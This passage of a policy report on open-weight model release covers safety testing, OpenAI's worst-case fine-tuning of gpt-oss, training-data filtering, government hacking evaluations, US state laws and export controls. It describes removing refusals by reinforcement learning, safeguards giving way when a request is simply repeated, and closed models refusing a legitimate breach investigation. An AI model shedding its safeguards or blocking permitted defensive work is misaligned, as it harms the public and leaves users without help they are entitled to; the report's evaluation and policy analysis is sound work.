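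*Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) states that signatories must test with methods that match what potential misusers could do, including fine-tuning. The developer of a closed model can argue that customers cannot retrain it, but the foundation can't make that argument because it would release the weights.

Qualified outsiders must also assess the model, unless the developer has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the access evaluators should get, such as the model's internal signals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Once the weights are public, everyone has the internal signals. But publishing the version with the fewest safeguards would save misusers the trouble of making their own,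 so the foundation should give it only to evaluators it has chosen, before release.

Some of the Code's measures lose their purpose once the weights are public:

| Measure | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The foundation can still change the model or cancel the release | New tests help users and the next model, but can't change existing copies |
| Training the model to refuse | Works on every copy | Users can train it away |
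| Filters and bans on misusers | Work for every user, since all access goes through the foundation | Work only on the cloud company's servers |
| Guarding the weights against theft | Prevents an untested model from getting out | Pointless, and the Code ends the duty |
| Incident reports | Cover thefts and accidents during testing | Still required, but the foundation depends on others to tell it |

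The Code gives developers two days to file a first incident report for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A company may learn this from its own logs, while the foundation is more likely to learn it from the news. Under the Code, developers should therefore follow the press, research papers and incident databases, and tell users where to report problems.

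### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version an attacker could make from it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who couldn't train such a model from scratch.

The researchers used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version on biology, with specialist data and a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

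The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the rest. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser.

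The hacking version barely improved. Its gains on professional-level exercises were within the margin of error, and without hints, every model scored zero in simulated computer networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. It mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

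OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach the High level even after this training, and that another open model already did about as well on most biology tests. OpenAI then published the weights.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, and OpenAI could retrain the model more skilfully than most attackers. However, the company was judging its own product, and the study examined only two of the Code's four risks. The researchers admit that they used simple tools and fairly small sets of training data, so a patient attacker might get further. They didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably exaggerated how dangerous gpt-oss was compared with them.

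The comparison with existing open models is harder to defend as a general rule. It measures *marginal* risk, the risk a release adds to that of models people can already download. Suppose five developers each publish a model that scores 3 points higher than the last on a dangerous task. Each can say that it added little, but the best open model now scores 15 points higher than before. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend judging the absolute level as well.

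### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The other approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on all the data, and others on data without text related to biological threats.

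Their filter first searched each document for listed terms. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of them, about 8.4% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small AI model read the flagged documents from the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. This took less than 1% of the training compute.

The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions related to biological threats. Models can guess many of the answers, and always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% right. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version of the test without showing the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of unrelated knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

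The team then tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. The models resisted this through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them also failed when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, whereas the filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same treatment.

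Filtering doesn't stop a user from supplying the missing information, and the filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defenses held up against fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The researchers also tried training models on false information about the subject, which didn't help and often raised their scores.

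These small models knew little biology even without a filter, so the results may not hold for a 400-billion-parameter model, which might infer some of the missing facts from general science. OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. The two results don't contradict each other, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing every flagged document.

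The consortium has enough computing power to filter its training data. Filtering took O'Brien and colleagues a day and a half on 80 chips. The large model's 20 trillion tokens are about 36 times as much text, so filtering them would take its 10,000 chips roughly half a day. However, an English word list won't catch Finnish documents, so the volunteers would have to write and test a list for every major language.

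Filtering could also make the model less useful to the hospital group. The researchers left virology out of their tests of general knowledge because it overlaps heavily with the material they removed, so those tests don't measure how much useful medical knowledge the model lost. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because an attacker mostly needs the same skills as any good programmer. The foundation has to decide before training, because afterwards it could only filter the data for the next model.

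### Government tests of open models

Governments also test open models after release, without needing the developer's help. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine sets of tasks in five fields. These are some of the results:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
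| Difficult hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| Rewriting tools in another programming language (private test) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

DeepSeek's own figures suggest that the model is about two months behind the leading American ones. CAISI puts the gap at about eight months, with performance close to GPT-5's. In this table, the model does worst on the first two tests, which DeepSeek didn't include in its own report. A developer may choose tests on which its model does well, and public questions can get into the training data, so private tests are more convincing. CAISI also fixed its list of tests in advance and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results.

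CAISI is not a neutral evaluator, though, because one of its stated aims is to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It also ran DeepSeek's model with the developer's recommended settings, which shows what an ordinary user gets but not what someone trying to misuse the model could get from it.

AISI's July 2026 analysis covers only hacking. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that need over ten years of experience. It also put the models in simulated company networks. One of these requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

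GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated networks it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this estimate less well than GLM-5.2. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the 32-step network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the leaders.

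AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has only a few simulated networks, which also lack the defenders and alarms that a real company would have. However, AISI probably underestimates the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. The open models' safeguards had little effect. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. The open models were also cheaper. A full run in the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

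The gap gives defenders of computer systems some time to prepare before models without reliable safeguards have the same abilities. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen so far, in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, open models would have caught up between August and November, but AISI warned against assuming this. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Its safeguards did not block offensive hacking either.

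### Testing the consortium's large model

METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has put a sample safety framework in the public domain, with sections on risk assessment, security, testing standards and outside evaluators. Instead of writing one from scratch, the foundation could adapt this framework before training starts, when it also has to decide what data to filter out.

After training, a small team should repeat OpenAI's exercise on private copies of the model, removing the refusals and then training for each dangerous skill. The extra compute is small, a few thousand chip-hours on top of the 27 million used for training, but expertise is harder to find. OpenAI could assume that it knew more about retraining models than an attacker would. A government or a criminal group could hire better engineers than a volunteer consortium has, so the consortium's own tests would probably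 underestimate the danger. The consortium therefore needs outside evaluators more than OpenAI does.

The team also has to avoid reading too much into small differences. Suppose the retrained model answers 52% of 500 biology questions correctly and the best existing open model answers 50%. If the team treats these results as two separate samples, the true difference could be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better. Abbas and colleagues recommend comparing the models question by question instead. If exactly one model was right on 60 of the questions, the range narrows to between 1 point worse and 5 points better, but the foundation still couldn't say whether its model was more capable.

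If the retrained model is clearly more dangerous than anything already available, the foundation can keep the weights private and let the cloud company offer access. This would disappoint volunteers who joined to build an open model, but the foundation wouldn't lose the open-source exemption by doing so, because the large model can't qualify for it anyway.

### Legal protection for independent testers

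The AI Act doesn't give general protection to people who test models uninvited. For an open model they need it less, because a licence such as Apache 2.0 already allows anyone to run and modify the weights and doesn't restrict what they publish about them. A tester working on her own computer isn't breaking into anybody else's. The risks that remain come from elsewhere:

- Extra terms can undo part of the licence's protection. An indemnity clause like the one in the first Apertus use policy might make a tester pay if someone sued the developer over her experiments.
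- If she tests the cloud company's service, its terms apply, and an attack on its servers could be a crime.
- Some output is illegal to produce or keep, such as sexual images of children. An open licence is no defence.

Signatories to the Code promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided that the evaluators act responsibly, for example by leaving users' private data alone and following the developer's disclosure procedure. The promise doesn't bind developers that haven't signed.

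People inside a project have stronger rights than outside researchers. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the directive covers volunteers as well as employees. If one of the 300 volunteers told the AI Office that the foundation had hidden a bad test result, the foundation could not lawfully punish her for it. An outside researcher with no working relationship to the project would not normally be covered.

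The foundation can fill much of this gap by publishing a one-page policy with the weights. In it, the foundation should promise not to take legal action over good-faith tests, give an address for reports and say how quickly it will answer them. The cloud company should make the same promise for its hosted service, because the foundation can't waive another organisation's rights.

### Reporting and fixing flaws in thousands of copies

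For ordinary software, researchers report a vulnerability privately, the maintainers fix it, and a public identification number lets users check whether their version is affected. No comparable system is in general use for flaws in model weights. A useful report of such a flaw would state the model's exact version, the settings, the input and how often the problem occurs, since a model can give different answers to the same question. EleutherAI similarly asks people who report faults in its harness for the version, the exact command and the full error message.

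Suppose a tester finds that the small model regularly recommends a tenfold overdose of a common medicine. The foundation should warn users immediately, so they can stop asking the model about doses while they wait for a correction. The cloud company can replace the model on its servers the same day. Everyone else has to see the warning and download the new 80-gigabyte version.

The hospital group has a harder job because its fine-tuned version probably has the fault too. It would have to fine-tune the corrected weights again on its billion tokens, which takes only about 135 chip-hours, and then repeat its medical checks, which take much longer. The foundation could save the group some of this work by publishing the examples used to correct the model, so that the group could train its existing version on them. The foundation can't contact every fine-tuner, since many republished models don't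 even keep the original copyright notice.

A new way around an open model's refusals is less urgent than it would be for a closed model, because anyone with the weights can already remove the refusals. A dangerous ability that nobody noticed before release is much worse, and releasing corrected weights wouldn't help, because a misuser would keep the old ones. In that case, the foundation should tell the AI Office and anyone who can prepare a defence, such as the maintainers of the software at risk, before it publishes any details. OpenAI was similarly careful with gpt-oss, describing its methods only in general terms and keeping the retrained weights private.

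If the foundation ignores a report, the start-up that built its recruitment tool on the model can complain to the AI Office. Article 89 of the Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain about its provider.

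## Checking American state laws and federal testing

People in the United States can download the foundation's weights as easily as people in Europe, so the foundation has to check American rules too. The main ones are three state laws, from California, New York and Illinois, and a federal programme for testing new models before release. The state laws sort developers by how much compute they used and how much money they earn, and publishing the weights makes almost no difference.

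Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first of these state laws, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

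### Ten to the 26th and $500 million

Under all three laws, a *frontier model* is a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is a person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it.

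AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, sets out a few basic duties for every frontier developer. When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that includes its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A model card can serve as the report. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

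*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

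Large frontier developers have much more to do. They must write and publish a *frontier AI framework* that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them, follow it, and review it every year. Their transparency reports must summarise the results of the tests and how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy most of this from California, often word for word, but they differ on several practical points:

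| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, plus a share of the regulator's costs | Every year, plus a fee |
| Outside audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
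| Framework of large developers | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. Each description is partly right. A developer needs only one calculation to find out whether the laws apply, but a large developer then has to deal with three regulators, two of which want it to register.

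New York's fines apply only to large developers and go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same maximums, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

### Published weights count as deployment

A developer *deploys* a frontier model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Anyone who downloads open weights can do all four, so publishing the weights is deployment. The definition doesn't mention payment or commercial activity, so American developers don't have to work out whether a free upload is commercial, which can be disputed at length in Europe.

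Under these laws, a developer does not deploy a model by making it available mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. If the consortium's model were big enough to be covered, the foundation could give a checkpoint to 50 named testers without publishing a transparency report. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for research, so a checkpoint under a research-only licence might not count as deployed there, although it would in the EU if the upload was commercial. Apache 2.0 allows use for any purpose, so a public download under that licence would count as deployment in all three states.

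Neither California nor New York exempts open models, and the definitions and main duties in the Illinois law don't mention them. New York does exempt accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing centre. These exemptions don't cover a university in Helsinki or Chicago, or a foundation that coordinates universities. State universities may also fall outside the New York and Illinois laws, because both define a "person" who can be a developer with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization". A public university could argue that it is governmental.

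Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies aren't frontier developers if they only host, license or build on other people's models. This exclusion protects Hugging Face, and it would protect the cloud company if that company only sold access.

Most fine-tuners wouldn't count as frontier developers either. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The hospital group would use far fewer, whichever model it started from. The compute total includes whatever a developer adds to an earlier model, so an afternoon of fine-tuning a frontier model might produce another one, but it wouldn't make the group a frontier developer. Illinois words its definition a little differently but probably means the same.

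Some of the provisions fit open models badly:

- One kind of critical safety incident is the unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. If the licence lets everyone modify the weights, no modification is unauthorised. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that a modified copy caused, if it found out.
- New York's law covers models "operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company can refuse customers from New York, but an open developer can't stop someone in Brooklyn from running a copy.
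- In Illinois, a large developer must keep the unredacted audit report until five years after it stops deploying the model. It's hard to say when that would be for weights that thousands of strangers still pass around.

The laws also limit the argument, which open developers often make, that dangerous information is already available. They exclude such information from catastrophic risk only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook but not existing open models, which OpenAI partly relied on for gpt-oss. That seems sensible, because comparing each release only with the last is a weak test.

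### The consortium's models under each law

The small model took 2.4 × 10^24 operations to train, about a fortieth of the American threshold of 10^26. The large one took 4.8 × 10^25, nearly five times the EU's systemic-risk threshold but less than half the American one. Neither is therefore a frontier model under California, New York or Illinois law, and the consortium could publish both without sending anything to those states.

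To reach 10^26, the consortium would have to train the large model on about 22 trillion more tokens, which is more than it used the first time.

If the cloud company had developed the large model alone and earned $2 billion a year, the result would be the same, because revenue matters only for developers that have already passed the compute threshold. A much richer company could also publish the model on the same terms.

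Revenue starts to matter if the model is bigger. If the developer trained the same 400 billion parameters on 45 trillion tokens, it would use about 1.08 × 10^26 operations:

| Model | Developer | Frontier model? | Duties in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2.4 × 10^24 | Foundation or cloud company | No | None |
| Large, 4.8 × 10^25 | Foundation or cloud company | No | None |
| Longer run, 1.08 × 10^26 | Foundation | Yes | Transparency report, incident reports, no misleading statements |
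| Longer run, 1.08 × 10^26 | Cloud company | Yes | The same, plus a framework, risk summaries, registration in New York and Illinois, and a yearly audit in Illinois |

The foundation's duties in the third row are light. Its model card would satisfy the transparency report requirement, and the laws wouldn't require it to run any safety tests before publishing the weights. The cloud company would have to assess the same model for catastrophic risk and explain how it had addressed that risk. Yet the model is just as dangerous whoever publishes it, and the foundation is less able than the company to test it well. The EU would give both the full safety duties.

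California's legislators knew about this weakness and acknowledged in the law's opening findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consult the open-source community, among others, and consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them.

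The foundation could also become a large developer without earning much itself. If the cloud company appointed most of the foundation's board, it would probably control the foundation, and its $2 billion would count as an affiliate's revenue. Donating chips would not count as control. In New York and Illinois, a developer can also be a "group of persons acting in concert", so volunteers without a legal entity could together be one developer, a question the EU leaves open. But a regulator might then treat the whole consortium as the developer and add up its members' revenue, including the cloud company's. The definitions don't explain how to count a group's revenue. A consortium planning a run above 10^26 should therefore make the foundation independent in practice and write down that the cloud company only supplies machines.

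### Why SB 1047 alarmed open-source developers

California's legislature passed a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The law he signed a year later also depends on size, which is somewhat inconsistent with that objection.

Open-source developers had two main complaints. The first was that the bill required a developer to be able to shut down a covered model completely, which is impossible once other people have copies of the weights. Legislators later limited the duty to copies that the developer controls, which largely answered the objection.

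The complaint about derivatives was harder to answer. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor versions others made from it would cause mass casualties or similar harm. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a fine-tuned version became a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. For a dense model with 400 billion parameters, that is 12.5 trillion tokens. Removing the model's refusals with 300 million tokens would take about 40,000 times less computation, so the original developer would still have been responsible for the result.

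The alarm was reasonable on this point, though somewhat overdone for volunteer projects. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The consortium's large model used about 27 million chip-hours, so it would have passed $100 million only if renting a chip cost more than about $3.70 an hour. The model would also have fallen below the bill's initial compute threshold. From 2027, however, a new state body would have set that threshold, and developers couldn't have known in advance how low it would be.

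MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how, after the veto, an expert report for the governor recommended transparency and reporting, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rebuilt SB 53 around those ideas. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and doesn't make developers responsible for what others do with a model. A later California Assembly analysis lists further cuts, including a lighter report for developers with less than $500 million in revenue and a narrower list of incidents, some of which now count only if they cause harm.

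New York's law also shrank. The final version dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Illinois then required outside audits, but only for large developers.

### Federal testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which companies give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the order warned against "overly burdensome regulation". The administration was mainly worried about hacking. In April, Anthropic had said that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and had restricted access to it.

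The White House finished the framework for these tests by its deadline of 1 August, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Officials discussed it with companies at a closed meeting on 4 August. The public's information comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

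The most detailed account is Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, in the *Wall Street Journal*. It reports that the framework asks companies to submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities for government review. Open-weight models from American companies are exempt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part, while Meta and SpaceX might not. Companies may also disagree with the White House about what "state-of-the-art" means. The programme is voluntary, but executives told the newspaper that skipping the review would be risky, especially if somebody later found a safety problem.

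Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, mentions only American models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not be tested either. These accounts are consistent if the framework asks only for closed American models, which would leave out every open-weight model, wherever its developer is based. That is the best reading of the evidence, though only the framework's text could confirm it.

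The exemption means less for Chinese developers than the headlines suggest. They would be unlikely to give the American government unreleased models voluntarily, and it can test any open-weight model once it is public, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Arguments for and against the exemption

The administration wants to encourage American open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that they have a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours. Chinese companies have released a series of strong open models, including Kimi K3 in July, and officials don't want to slow American competitors. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) stresses the low cost of the models that the plan would exempt.

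Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that open models help security because defenders can use them for work that closed models refuse. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, it first tried Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it looked like hacking. Hugging Face then used a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which helped it reconstruct what had happened. This is a good example of why defenders need access to capable open models, but it doesn't show that those models should be released without testing. A 30-day test would hardly have kept GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face.

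Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. His company sells only closed ones, so he would gain if the government slowed down open rivals. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has campaigned against restrictions. His company makes open models and sells the chips that people run them on, but neither man's interests show whether he is right.

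The best objection to the exemption is that nobody can recall published weights, so testing before release matters most for the models that the framework exempts.

The exemption makes a difference only when an open American model is among the leaders in hacking, because a model that lags behind isn't state-of-the-art and wouldn't need review anyway. For now, it is largely true that open models are several months behind and that the government has already seen the same abilities in closed ones. But this lag doesn't justify the exemption, because an open model among the leaders wouldn't have it.

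The framework almost certainly doesn't affect the consortium, whose models are open and well behind the leaders. That could change if the foundation found the large model too dangerous to publish and left an American cloud company to sell access to it. The model would then be closed, and the company would be expected to submit it if the model's hacking abilities were good enough.

Nobody outside the meetings can check any of this. The White House still hadn't published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and there was no sign of a public version by early December. Open developers can't find out whether "open" includes models with restrictive licences, such as Llama's, or models that people can download only with the developer's approval.

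### Bills in Congress

Congress is considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, which advanced on 1 September 2026. The bill would encourage the use of qualifying American open models at home and abroad, and require regular public announcements about the risks of models from "foreign adversaries", according to Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. This opinion article in a Chinese state newspaper accuses the United States of double standards, but its summary of the bill matches The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

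As reported, the bill promotes some models and warns about others but adds no duties for developers. Its definitions could still affect people who build on others' weights. For example, a warning about Seed-OSS-36B, from the Chinese company ByteDance, could also deter customers from using Hermes 4.3, the American model built on it.

Other proposals would override the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws that the department considered too burdensome. Attorneys general from 22 states objected, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the funding effort as stalled by June.

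On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models. States could still regulate how people use models and pass general laws that also affect AI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explains. In place of the state rules, companies with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained the most powerful models would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every six months, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

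The draft keeps the states' revenue threshold, so it would probably do little for open projects. Broadband Breakfast's account suggests that the draft's binding safety rules apply only to large developers. If so, a foundation that published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations could be exempt from even the light state duties without taking on any federal ones.

Senate negotiators went further in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let Washington block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Blocking an open-weight model would be useful only before its release, so the government would need to see such models in advance, which the August framework reportedly doesn't call for.

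As of early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed any of these bills. The three state laws therefore stand, and a developer planning a training run above 10^26 operations should prepare for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on 1 January.

Some people outside Congress want to tie open releases to testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American laboratories the antitrust protection they have requested so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each only after passing an independent risk evaluation.

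## Releasing weights across borders

When the foundation uploads the small model, people in Seattle and Chengdu can download it within the hour, without it going through customs. Governments can try to stop weights from leaving a country, or to stop people from using them once they arrive. In 2026 the United States and China considered both, largely because of one Chinese model.

### Why American export controls leave out published weights

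An export control requires a licence to send particular goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main export control system. Sending a controlled file to another country counts as an export. Giving it to a foreign national inside the United States can also count, and lawyers call this a *deemed export*.

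The regulations don't cover software or technology that someone has *published*, meaning made available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Refusing a licence to one foreign buyer achieves little when anybody can read the same material online, and requiring permission to publish comes close to censorship. Weights on a public page under Apache 2.0 fit this exclusion well, but a checkpoint that the foundation gives to 50 named testers does not, because the testers may not pass it on.

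The Biden administration made the first attempt to control weights directly with a rule issued in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces this threshold to a 2023 executive order. The rule exempted open-weight models because BIS judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release could have exempted more closed models.

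The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, describes the controls on models as unenforced. The withdrawal did not affect the consortium, which publishes its weights and used less than half of 10^26 operations on its large model.

### Where controls can still work

Developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. One obvious chokepoint is a company's own servers. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to make its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models available to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's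 nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, and the government never published the letter.

If the department had sent the same letter to a developer whose weights were already public, the developer could have closed its own API, but people would have kept using the copies they had downloaded.

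A government could also act earlier, while the weights are still a private file. It's doubtful whether American officials could use export controls to forbid publication, because publishing the weights takes them outside the regulations. The nearest precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software online, and Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his own, sued. An appeals court sided with him in 1999, holding that source code could be protected speech. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court decided.

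Weights are harder to classify as speech than source code, since nobody writes or reads them line by line. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

The computing power for a developer's next model is another chokepoint, and Washington turned to it in November.

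### Chinese rules for public services and research

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, respect intellectual property and keep output within the state's content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators can order technical measures, such as blocking, against a foreign service that breaks the rules.

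The Measures don't apply to companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. They have no exemption for open-source models, but developers need one less than in the EU because weights are hard to describe as a service. The duties therefore fall mainly on whoever runs a chatbot for Chinese users. If the consortium uploaded a checkpoint every evening, it would probably remain outside the Measures, but in the EU the second upload might make the foundation a provider. A Shanghai company that put the small model behind a public chat page would have to do the filing itself.

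### Beijing's plan to control exports of weights

Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) in July 2026 about limiting the transfer of weights abroad. On 16 October, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence.

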